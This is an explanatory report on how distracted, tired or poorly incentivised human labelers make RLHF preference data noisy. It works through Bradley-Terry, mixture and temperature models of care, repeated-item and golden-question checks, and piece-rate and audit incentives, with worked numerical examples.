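# How distraction, low motivation and payment make human feedback noisy

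## How comparisons by paid labelers become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for the behavior they want, such as a tactful answer or a useful summary, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a core intuition behind the method, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the current form of RLHF in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat among the systems whose makers relied on it.

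Most of the people who make the comparisons are paid. Papers call them annotators, raters or crowd workers; this report calls them all labelers. Some read closely, but others, or the same people an hour later, are tired, bored, distracted or in a hurry. Careful and careless judgments go into the same training data, and the developer usually cannot tell them apart. Researchers have to measure how much damage this does, and understanding their measurements requires knowing how a single choice becomes a number that later training tries to raise.

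### From a choice on a screen to a trained model

In an early Anthropic interface, which Lambert reproduces, the labeler talks with a model, receives two candidate replies and chooses between them on an eight-point scale. The scale runs from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Before training, Anthropic reduced each rating to a record of only which reply was better, and Lambert notes that other teams do the same.

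Some newer projects require more work from labelers. Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI qui lisent vos conversations sur ChatGPT*, a French summary of reporting by the news site 404 Media, describes an OpenAI project in which about a hundred contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractor sums up in one sentence what the user wanted, compares four answers, notes at least three points on which they match or miss the intended behavior, scores each answer from 1 to 7 and justifies the choice in writing. Developers can turn such scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

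Each comparison produces a preference label, which records the prompt, the two outputs, and which output the labeler judged better. When several labelers judge the same outputs, developers combine their answers, a step that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) includes in its outline of the method. If they use a majority vote, a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous verdict.

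The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on a large stock of these labels. It takes in a prompt and one output and returns a single number. Labels contain choices and no numbers, so the developer needs an assumption to connect the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the form that *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) gives, the log-odds of a labeler preferring output A to output B equal the difference between their rewards, r(A) − r(B). Solved for the probability, this becomes

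P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeler picks A. With a gap of 0 the probability is 0.50, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

Training works backward from the labels to the rewards. Since nobody knows the true rewards, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. When the gap is 1, the reward model gives a 0.73 probability that a labeler will choose A. A label for A then widens the gap with a force of 0.27, which is 1 minus 0.73, and a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. The less expected label therefore pushes almost three times as hard. The pushes balance, and the gap stays at 1, when 73 of every 100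 labels favor A. A label for B has the same effect whether the labeler found a flaw in A or read neither answer.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates new outputs. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Unless the developer collects a fresh round of labels, no labeler checks these new outputs, so the policy learns the reward model's mistakes. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, so the policy still learns from the labelers' mistakes.

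### What a preference label leaves out

A preference label doesn't record whether a phone rang while the labeler was reading the second answer, how long they had been working, whether the topic interested them, how the job paid or when the batch was due. Casper and colleagues write the usual assumption as y = f(H, x, ε), where y is the feedback, H the human, x the example and ε random noise. All of these unrecorded conditions have to go into ε, as if they were random.

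Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that current RLHF methods often fail to model the context in which people give feedback. They propose making some of this context explicit by attaching a "feedback state" to each judgment. Part of this state describes the person and may include what they know and how exhausted they are.

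A smaller change to the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the reward gap by a reliability coefficient, β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a way to find out which of several labelers to trust. At β = 0 the labeler chooses at random, and as β grows the labeler picks the higher-reward output nearly every time. But β and the gap enter the formula only as a product. A labeler with β = 1 facing a gap of 1 picks the higher-reward output with probability 0.73, as does a labeler with β = 0.5 facing a gap of 2. One person's choices therefore can't show whether the outputs were close in reward or the person was unreliable. Comparing several people helps, but only on the assumption that they all want the same thing. Other researchers have estimated β by asking questions whose right answers they already knew, which Kaufmann and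 colleagues consider infeasible for most tasks.

### Four reasons why labels conflict

People who compare the same two outputs agree in roughly three out of four cases, according to figures collected by Kaufmann and colleagues. If a hundred labelers compare one pair of outputs, and 73 choose A and 27 choose B, at least four different situations could have produced that split.

It could be carelessness. Perhaps 54 of the hundred clicked without reading and split evenly, 27 each way, while the 46 who did read all preferred A. (Mathematical models call the share of items a labeler judges with care the commitment level.)

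The cause could be the item's difficulty. All hundred labelers may have read closely, and 27 still missed the flaw in B because it is hard to find. Careful reading does not solve this problem. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time to look.

Or the labelers may differ in taste. If 73 prefer a short answer and 27 a thorough one, and each would choose the same way tomorrow, no label is a mistake. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats this as the first problem with RLHF and frames it as a question of whose feedback the developers collect. Metz and colleagues point out that a true reward may not exist where people judge by subjective criteria, such as beauty.

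Finally, the labelers may have had no stable opinion. Kaufmann and colleagues draw on psychological research which holds that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. The wording of the question, the order of the items or an example seen a minute earlier can then change the answer. If asked again next week, many of the hundred would switch sides, and the total might still be 73 to 27.

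The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of 1 in all four cases, but the developer should treat them differently. If half the labelers were not reading, the real gap is much wider than 1, and the developer should fix the working conditions or discount the labels. If the item was hard, the developer needs experts or better tools. If tastes differ, the single score is an average that suits the majority, and more careful labeling will not improve it. If the labelers had no opinion, it is unclear what the gap measures.

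The model does allow for error, but it assumes that labelers err often when two outputs are close in quality and rarely when they are far apart. Such errors are useful because, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, their frequency shows how much better one output is than the other, whereas a judge who never erred would show only which was better. Coin-flip labels do not provide this information, because they are unrelated to the outputs and are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones.

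Extra data can separate some of the causes of label noise. Showing a labeler the same pair twice identifies real differences of taste, because answers based on taste should stay the same. Including items with an obvious answer reveals which labelers are not reading. A training set with only one choice per labeler and pair allows neither check. Even with both checks, the causes overlap. Casper and colleagues note that a shortage of time, attention or care can amount to not having the information. A labeler with no time to look up a citation is in much the same position as one who cannot see it. Tiredness also makes moderately difficult items hard. Any estimate of the share of labels lost to carelessness therefore depends on how the researcher separates carelessness from other causes, which the labelers themselves might not be able to do.

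### Two accounts of the careless labeler

In their survey of what can go wrong with RLHF, Casper and colleagues list simple mistakes "due to limited time, attention, or care" as a separate problem. They attribute these mistakes to lack of interest in the task, declining attention, time constraints and human biases, and add that judging model outputs is demanding work, sometimes emotionally. They also point out that employers often pay per example, which gives labelers a reason to cut corners because they earn as much for a hasty judgment as for a careful one. This is an argument about incentives, and the survey doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The argument also applies to only some of the work, since a contractor on the OpenAI project above reported hourly pay of more than $50.

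Casper and colleagues also warn that labelers' mistakes may not be independent. For example, instructions to prefer text that meets certain constraints can lead many labelers to favor evasive or empty answers. Independent mistakes mostly add noise to a reward model, which more labels can reduce, but collecting more labels does not remove a bias that labelers share. Kaufmann and colleagues report one such bias, a preference for assertive answers over factual ones, and attribute it to the effort of checking facts. Haste might make this bias worse, but that is an untested conjecture.

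By 2023 some workers had also begun to give their tasks to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking a person, and the practice has continued. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, relaying 404 Media's interviews from September 2026, describes contractors who were fired for it and another who admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst output on purpose. These few anonymous accounts give little indication of how common the behavior is.

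The survey divides its problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones. It classes careless mistakes as tractable, although according to a footnote no one can eliminate them entirely. It classes the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. These classifications are slightly in tension, because the obvious remedies for carelessness are slower work, second opinions and better pay, all of which use money that could have bought more labels.

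Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticize the mathematics in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. In this setting, a Boltzmann distribution is a rule by which people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random errors. For two options, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula with its β. Researchers who use it treat the human as noisy but unbiased, and as the same human throughout. Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic.

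The model must be personal because conscientiousness and prior knowledge affect how someone judges, so an expert and a novice give reliable answers to different questions. It must account for context, which includes when and where the judging happens and what norms surround it. A doctor assessing a medical system, for example, is likely to take more care than someone trying out a phone assistant. The model must also be dynamic because people learn during the work and their energy and motivation rise and fall. The same labeler may be less reliable at four in the afternoon than at ten in the morning. A single β, estimated once, doesn't capture these differences.

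This position paper reports no experiments and mainly offers a list of eighteen research questions, including how far a system can trust an individual user's responses. Its authors acknowledge that the simple models keep learning tractable, and they expect more realistic ones to make reinforcement learning harder. Their case against existing simulations is strong, though. The B-Pref benchmark imitates irrational judges, including ones who make mistakes or give too much weight to what they saw last, but its designers did not base it on human data, so developers who use it are testing how their algorithms handle invented flaws in judgment.

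### Human labels in 2026

How much this matters depends partly on how much labeling people still do. Developers can do without labelers where a program can check the answer, but no program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards as a prominent approach for reasoning tasks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every prompt in the language model's reinforcement learning data allows an unambiguous check, so its developers don't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Automatic checks also have faults. In three settings, Chang and colleagues found that scores from a checker sensitive to answer format rose more than the actual correctness of the answers did.

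AI feedback applies more widely, since a language model can compare any two texts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* classes Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles, as AI feedback, but finds that most providers depend heavily on human feedback. Smaller teams may also use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, used an open one and collected no new human labels. It took only the prompts from a well-known preference dataset. Such a recipe may still depend on earlier human labeling, because whatever judgments shaped the reward model also influence the result.

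People still choose between outputs at the large companies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors at Anthropic, states that human feedback keeps "a central role" in training after the initial text-prediction stage, although that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone and often uses synthetic data generated from a written specification or constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document that International Business Times cites.

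Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the same model, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning without separating human from machine judgments. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data and data created by the company and its vendors, but has no separate entry for preference labels. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

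## Mathematical models of a labeler who is not always paying attention

The plain Bradley-Terry model has no term for a labeler who clicks without reading. To work out how such clicks affect the learned reward, researchers add a single parameter for how careful the labeler is. The two ways of adding it give nearly the same predictions when the options are close in quality, but very different ones when one option is clearly better.

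### Two formulas for care

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat care as a switch. On each item the labeler either commits fully or assigns the label at random. A committed labeler picks output A with probability p, the share of the whole population that would prefer A. An uncommitted one picks it with probability 1/2. If the labeler commits on a share η of the items (the commitment level), the two cases add up to

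P(A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

This mixture model pulls every choice rate toward one half. If a labeler pays attention 70% of the time (η = 0.7) and picks A 80% of the time when attentive (p = 0.8), they pick A 71% of the time overall. The Bradley-Terry reward gap, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the rate of picking A, falls from 1.39 to 0.90. The reward model therefore learns a gap about a third smaller than careful labelers would have produced.

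*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) applies the same formula to ordinary chatbot users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and the user has no particular reason to answer carefully.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set the mixture beside a second formula, which keeps Bradley-Terry and multiplies the reward gap by a number θ between 0 and 1:

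P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(r(A) − r(B)))

Physicists would call θ an inverse temperature, and it falls as care falls. Mathematically, it is the reliability coefficient β from Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, capped at 1 and interpreted as effort. The table compares the two formulas at a care level of 0.7. The apparent gap is the gap a plain Bradley-Terry fit would give for a single pair.

| True reward gap | Careful labeler picks the better output | Mixture, η = 0.7 | Apparent gap | Temperature, θ = 0.7 | Apparent gap |
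|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 | 67% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 1.49 | 89% | 2.10 |
| 5 | 99% | 85% | 1.70 | 97% | 3.50 |

On the close pair, the difference between the two models would be too small to detect in any realistic dataset. On the easy pair, the labeler in the mixture model still picks the worse output 15% of the time, however bad it is, because 30% of the choices are coin flips. The apparent gap between the outputs can therefore never exceed 1.73. The labeler in the temperature model almost never misses a glaring difference. The mixture model thus suits someone who answers messages while clicking through the queue, and the temperature model suits someone who skims every item. Real labelers presumably do both, and the best sign of which is more common is how often they make errors on items that anyone who read them would get right.

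Both formulas give a labeler the same level of care on every item. Liu and colleagues call this a simplification, and Cai and Li suggest that users may read less carefully when the answers are long and detailed. This turns out to matter a good deal. (The labeler also chooses the level, partly in response to pay, which is the subject of the next section.)

### What random clicks cost

If all careful readers would prefer A, a coin-flip label is correct half the time, so a dataset in which 20% of the labels are coin flips has a flip rate of only 10%. The effect is smaller on less clear pairs. If careful readers choose A with probability p = 0.8, replacing 20% of their labels with coin flips raises the share of labels for B from 20% to 26%.

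Liu and colleagues cite reports that many preference datasets have noise rates above 20%. If all of that noise came from random clicks on clear pairs, more than 40% of the labels would have to be coin flips, because a coin flip is wrong only half the time. That share seems too high for inattention alone, and it seems more likely that much of the reported noise comes from disagreement or difficult pairs.

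Under the temperature formula with one θ for everybody, random answers shrink every gap between rewards by the same factor and leave the ranking of outputs unchanged. A developer who only wanted the ranking could ignore the problem. But training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that penalty does not shrink, so it counts for more relative to the reward.

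The usual penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The best policy under this trade-off gives each output its starting probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and λ is 0.5. With a reward gap of 1.39, training pushes the ratio of A to B to 16 to 1, so the policy produces A 94% of the time. With the shrunken gap of 0.90, the ratio is 6 to 1 and the share is 86%, so the policy still favors A, but by less than it should.

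Since only the ratio r/λ matters, the developer can undo a uniform shrinkage by lowering λ, here to about 0.32. This works less well if the labelers' care varies by subject. Suppose rested people labeled the coding prompts and exhausted people labeled the medical ones. A single λ for the whole run then lets the policy move further on coding than on medicine only because the coding labelers were less tired.

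Under the mixture, no choice of λ repairs the reward completely, because the labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. For any three outputs A, B and C, that model requires the reward gap from A to C to equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. For example, suppose careful labelers prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 94% of the time. These rates fit Bradley-Terry exactly, with a gap of 1.39 between neighboring outputs. At η = 0.7 the rates become 71%, 71% and 81%, which correspond to gaps of 0.90, 0.90 and 1.44. The first two gaps add up to 1.79 before rounding, well above 1.44, so no three rewards match all three rates. With equally many labels for each pair, maximum likelihood gives a gap of about 0.79 between neighboring outputs, which is too small to match their rates and makes the total gap from A to C too large.

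Random clicks also increase the number of labels needed to establish which of two outputs of nearly equal quality is better. This number grows in proportion to 1/η², so the developer needs about twice as many labels at η = 0.7 as with fully careful labelers, and four times as many at η = 0.5. Buying more labels can establish which output is preferred, but it doesn't correct the estimate of how strong the preference is. If the right choice rate is 80%, even a million labels at η = 0.7 would give a rate of about 71%.

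### When carelessness reverses a reward

These models assume that careless labelers click at random. A labeler in a hurry may instead use a shortcut, such as judging answers by their length, which is visible without reading them.

Suppose careful labelers prefer the longer of two answers 40% of the time, while careless ones always pick it. If labelers pay attention to 70% of items (η = 0.7), the longer answer gets 0.7 × 40% + 30% = 58% of the labels. Its reward relative to the shorter answer should be −0.41, but the reward model learns +0.32. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy toward the answer that careful labelers like less. In this example, the reversal starts once labelers skip more than one item in six. The harm is smaller if careless labelers pick the longer answer only 70% of the time. Its share is then 49%, so the labels show almost a tie even though careful labelers clearly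 prefer the shorter answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model the choice rate as an average of Bradley-Terry probabilities over the states that labelers are in while they work, with a separate reward gap for each state. Shifts that are independent and centered on a stable preference act as extra noise. But if some states persist and push judgments one way, the resulting errors don't cancel in aggregation, even when each labeler's state is independent of everyone else's. When labelers share conditions, their states may also be correlated, in which case a thousand labels contain less information than a thousand independent ones would. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis, along with a way to audit for it, and has no data on how large such shifts are.

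Even shifts that average to zero change the choice rate, though. If the true gap is 1.39 and a passing mood raises it by 2 half the time and lowers it by 2 the other half, the choice rate is the average of 97% and 35%, which is 66%, instead of the 80% that the average gap would give. Collecting more labels reduces the scatter around 66% but does not bring the rate back to 80%.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates repeated errors with a commuter who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is the best. The standard noisy-choice model treats each day's error as independent, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, whereas most people would expect route A. Laidlaw and Dragan instead model a person as having a consistent way of acting, which the system infers from the person's past actions. In a cooperative cooking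 game, their model predicted real players far better than the standard one did. The paper studies actions rather than labeling, but the same reasoning applies to labelers, since a labeler who uses a shortcut will probably keep using it.

Developers can design the interface to keep some habits from biasing the labels. If a labeler always clicks on the left-hand answer and the interface places the answers at random, the labeler's choices are as random as coin flips. Random placement doesn't correct a habit of choosing the longer answer, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

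### What the learned reward averages

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Interruptions, moods and shortcuts are all examples. Others in the paper include who the labeler is, which instructions the labeler followed, and the day of the week. When this context is missing from the data, the reward model still has to give each output a single score, so it must combine judgments made in different contexts.

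Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is the probability that a labeler prefers it to another output, averaged over all the outputs it could be compared with. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score.

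This result explains why uniform coin flips are fairly harmless. They turn every average win rate w into 1/2 + η(w − 1/2), which changes the spacing between outputs but not their order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for noise in how much a person values each output. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every output, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions.

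The condition "the same distribution for every output" matters because even perfectly random clicks, with no shortcut involved, can reverse a ranking if they fall more heavily on some outputs than on others. This could happen if labelers are less attentive to long answers, as Cai and Li suggest they may be. In an example with three outputs, careful labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 86% of the time. A's average win rate is 73% and B's is 60%, so A correctly ranks first. If A is so long that labelers judge only 40% of its comparisons carefully and click at random on the rest, while still judging B against C carefully every time, A beats B 54% of the time and C 64% of the time, an average of 59%. B wins 46% of its comparisons with A and 80% of those with C, an average of 63%. B now ranks first, even though most labels comparing the two still favor A.

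A second weakness of the Borda count is that it counts wins but ignores their margins. In a synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, outputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an output's value is the number itself. From 0.8 upward, its value is either twice the number or zero, depending on an unobserved coin toss. An output at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, and one at 0.6 is worth 0.6. But the output at 0.9 wins most of its comparisons when its value is doubled and loses most when its value is zero, so it wins 50% on average, while the output at 0.6 wins 70%. A reward model trained on such comparisons ranks 0.6 above 0.9. In the test, the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average value.

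A cleverer training method could not, in general, recover the average value from the same labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method fails in some case, even with unlimited comparisons. Similarly, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when a population has at least two types of user, no method can always learn the ranking by average reward without information about who gave each label. Yet most of the methods covered in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) use only the pooled choice rates.

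The average value is the wrong target when the hidden context is whether the labeler read the answers, because the developer wants the judgment the labeler would have made with care. To recover that judgment, the developer needs some evidence about which labels were made carefully. Averaging is easier to defend when the hidden context is a difference in income or taste, since a developer may well want to give everyone's values some weight, though it is still debatable whether to count how often an answer wins or by how much.

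Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy by having the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range indicates that something hidden affects the labels. They tried this on a public Anthropic dataset in which labelers had judged some of the pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels, and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness labels. When it trained on both sets with the instructions left out, the figure fell to 53%. The method therefore detected that a variable was missing, but it can't identify which one. The unexplained 11% in the helpfulness labels could come from haste, hard items or differences of opinion.

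### Repeated items and their ambiguity

Showing a labeler the same item twice looks like a direct test of care, and Liu and colleagues work out what it measures. Suppose a labeler who is careless about an item clicks at random on both occasions. The two labels agree half the time. A careful labeler usually agrees with the earlier choice, but may waver, so Liu and colleagues let δ stand for the labeler's own instability: with probability δ the second answer is no better than a guess. The two careful labels then agree with probability 1 − δ/2. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

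P(same answer twice) = (1 − η)/2 + η(1 − δ/2) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Because η and δ enter only through the product η(1 − δ), inattention and indecision can produce the same repeat rate. A labeler who skips 30% of the items but has firm opinions (η = 0.7, δ = 0.1) repeats the same answer 81.5% of the time, as does a conscientious labeler who reads 90% of the items and often cannot decide (η = 0.9, δ = 0.3). An employer who dismissed everyone below 85% would dismiss the conscientious labeler along with the careless one. Liu and colleagues argue that δ should be small for a committed labeler, which is reasonable for clear pairs but less so for two competent answers that differ in tone.

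The derivation also assumes that a labeler who is careless the first time they see an item is careless the second time. This is plausible for someone who finds certain topics dull, but not for someone whose phone rings at random. If care varies independently between the two showings, both labels carry information only with probability η², and the formula becomes 1/2 + η²(1 − δ)/2. At δ = 0.1, the same 81.5% then implies a commitment level of 0.84 instead of 0.70. Estimates of carelessness from repeated items therefore depend on whether carelessness is assumed to persist from one showing to the next.

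The consistency test can miss labelers who use shortcuts. A labeler who always picks the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent. So is one who always clicks on the left, unless the interface swaps the answers, in which case that labeler picks a different answer after every swap.

Comparing labelers with an expert avoids δ but introduces disagreement between labeler and expert. In Liu and colleagues' model, the two agree with probability 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), where q is the probability that the expert picks A. If p and q are both 0.8, a fully careful labeler agrees with the expert only 68% of the time, and one with η = 0.7 agrees 63% of the time. This five-point difference is small enough to be hard to detect in a sample. The same two labelers would score 95% and 81.5% on repeated items with δ = 0.1.

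Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, model a person who may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference. An interface that forces a choice turns "no preference" into a coin flip. From single anonymous labels, one can then learn only which way the population leans on average, and by how much. An even split could come from two equal camps with firm preferences or from a crowd in which nobody has a preference. Asking the same person twice resolves part of this ambiguity. Suppose two different people disagree on 40% of pairs, and one person asked twice gives a different answer on 15%. The 25-point difference comes from stable differences between people. The other 15 points could come from wavering or from coin flips, and repeated items can't separate the two.

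Saravanan and colleagues propose letting people abstain, which directly reveals how often they have no preference. They confirmed their proofs on synthetic data built to match the model. With real labelers, the abstain button will probably detect honest uncertainty better than carelessness, because someone who did not read the answers has no reason to admit it and may click on A just as quickly.

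Golden questions give cleaner evidence, because labelers should almost never disagree or waver on an item with an obvious answer. The mixture model then predicts a success rate of 1/2 + η/2, which is 85% for the first of the two labelers above and 95% for the second. Liu and colleagues conclude from their analysis that such questions should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary items. Otherwise, a labeler could recognize the test and pay attention for just that item. The test also needs enough questions, because on twenty the two labelers would average 17 and 19 correct answers, and luck alone could easily produce that difference.

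### What a developer gains by estimating care

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give the fullest test of whether such estimates are worth the trouble. They use the temperature formula, whose coefficient β researchers often leave at 1. A program has to infer which colors a person values on a small grid of colored squares. The person's feedback can be a comparison of two routes, a demonstration of a good route, or a command to stop. To estimate β, they first tell the person which colors to value and see how well the feedback fits. They do this with four sets of practice values, collecting five answers for each.

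In simulations, the program with a fitted β did about as well as one that had the true value, and much better than the default when the simulated person made many errors. Assuming too much reliability was worse than assuming too little, because it gives mistakes too much weight. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the person picks the worse option by mistake. With β = 1, the program gives such a mistake a probability of 12%, so it has little effect. With β = 3, the probability is 0.25%, so the same mistake counts as almost fifty times stronger evidence against the true reward.

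Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Fitting β still helped when these people were short-sighted or noticed only the most intense part of an experience, though the fitted program often did much worse than one given the exact bias. Fitting β didn't help when they were over-optimistic. This matches the distinction between shrinkage and reversal, because lowering β makes the program rely less on the labels but doesn't correct for the direction of their bias.

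They then ran a study with seven people. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. For comparisons, it did no worse than the default but helped little, because people compared routes almost perfectly. This gives little support for applying the method to preference labels, which are comparisons. But judging two short routes on a grid is much easier than judging two pages of medical advice, and fitting β helped where the task was hard.

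The practice rewards are the main obstacle to using this method on language, because an employer can hardly tell someone exactly how much to value tact, as they could with red squares. The nearest substitute is golden questions, which have obvious answers. These suit the mixture model better than the temperature formula because the success rate on them gives η directly, whereas estimating θ also requires the size of the reward gap, which is unknown.

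The simplest way to use an estimate of η is to put it into the training formula. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a label for B on a pair with a learned gap of 5 in A's favor reduces that gap with a gradient of 0.99, nearly the maximum. If the developer trains with the mixture formula at η = 0.7, the gradient drops to 0.03, because the label is far more likely to be a careless click than a real preference. On a pair with a gap of 1, where an attentive labeler could well prefer B, the gradient drops only from 0.73 to 0.41. The correction thus removes most of the influence of implausible labels while keeping much of the influence of debatable ones. This works only if the mixture is the right model, and the correction would help very little if labelers used a shortcut such as judging responses by length.

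The other use is to drop unreliable people. Cai and Li estimate η for each user by showing replies from a stronger and a weaker language model and counting how often the user prefers the stronger model's reply. This count is ambiguous, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive in a population that prefers it 60% of the time, or attentive on only 20% of items in a population that always prefers it. Cai and Li resolve this by assuming that the population's preference is known from a few dozen expert labels and is the same for every user. An attentive user who likes the weaker model's style would therefore look careless.

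The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, using an existing reward model for attentive labeling and coin flips for careless labeling. Dropping the fifth of users with the lowest estimated attentiveness raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by one to six percentage points. When both replies came from the same language model, the win rate was 59% with or without dropping users, although removing the truly careless users would have raised it to 67%. When the two sources are equally good, attentive and careless users both choose each source half the time, so the counts can't distinguish between them.

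## Models of payment and hidden effort

The same person may label carefully for one employer and carelessly for another, because careful reading takes time and often earns nothing extra. Dropping the least attentive labelers therefore makes less sense than it would if care were a fixed trait. Economists use the term moral hazard when one person pays another to do something that takes effort but can't properly observe whether they do it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from adverse selection, where the employer doesn't know what kind of person it is hiring. Hiring a labeler who lacks the knowledge to judge medical answers is an example of adverse selection, while moral hazard arises when a labeler has the knowledge but doesn't find it worth using at the going rate. A different pay rule might change what the second labeler does.

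### The company sets the rules and the labeler chooses the effort

Liu and colleagues analyze preference labeling with the standard principal-agent model. The company (the principal) first announces how much it will pay and how the pay will depend on a check of some of the labels. The labeler (the agent) then accepts or declines. A labeler who accepts chooses η, the share of items to judge with care. The company never observes η, so it pays according to the result of the check, which depends partly on luck.

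Each side has a utility, a number that measures how well it does:

labeler's utility = G(w) − E(η)

company's utility = μ(η) − w

Here w is the payment, G(w) is what the money is worth to the labeler, E(η) is the cost of the effort, and μ(η) is what labels of that quality are worth to the company. Liu and colleagues assume that each further bit of care costs the labeler at least as much as the last and benefits the company no more. They also assume that the labeler is risk-averse, and so would prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150.

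If the company could observe η, it could write the level it wanted into the contract and pay just enough to make the job worth taking. Economists call this outcome the first-best, and it need not involve full attention. With the functions from one set of simulations by Liu and colleagues (μ = ½η^0.8, G = 1 − e^−w and E = 0.18η²), the best level is about 0.94, because the last few percent of care would cost the company more than the better labels are worth.

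When η is hidden, the company cannot enforce such a contract. A labeler on flat pay does best by choosing η = 0, since effort is burdensome and earns nothing extra. The company therefore has to tie pay to the check and accept whatever η the labeler then prefers. The best outcome it can achieve this way is the second-best, and the difference between its utility in the two cases is its loss from hidden effort.

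Paying for results instead would not solve the problem. The trained model's performance is a late and noisy measure, and it reflects the work of many labelers and data from other sources. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* summarizes a 1982 argument by Bengt Holmström about joint work, where each person supplies all of their own effort but receives only a share of what it produces. If a thousand labelers split the proceeds equally, a labeler whose care adds $100 to the model's value earns 10 cents for it.

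### A piece-rate example

Suppose a company pays a piece rate of $1 a label, and a labeler values an hour of time at $10. Careful work takes six minutes a label and guessing takes one, so a careful labeler earns $10 an hour and a guesser earns $60. A careful label costs the labeler $1 of time and a guess costs about 17 cents, so guessing saves about 83 cents a label.

The company audits 5% of the labels and fines the labeler for each failure. A guess fails an audit half the time, and careful work never fails. Each guess therefore has a 2.5% chance of leading to a fine. Careful work earns the labeler more than guessing only if 2.5% of the fine is more than 83 cents. The fine for one bad label therefore has to be more than $33, which is more than a labeler earns in three hours of careful work.

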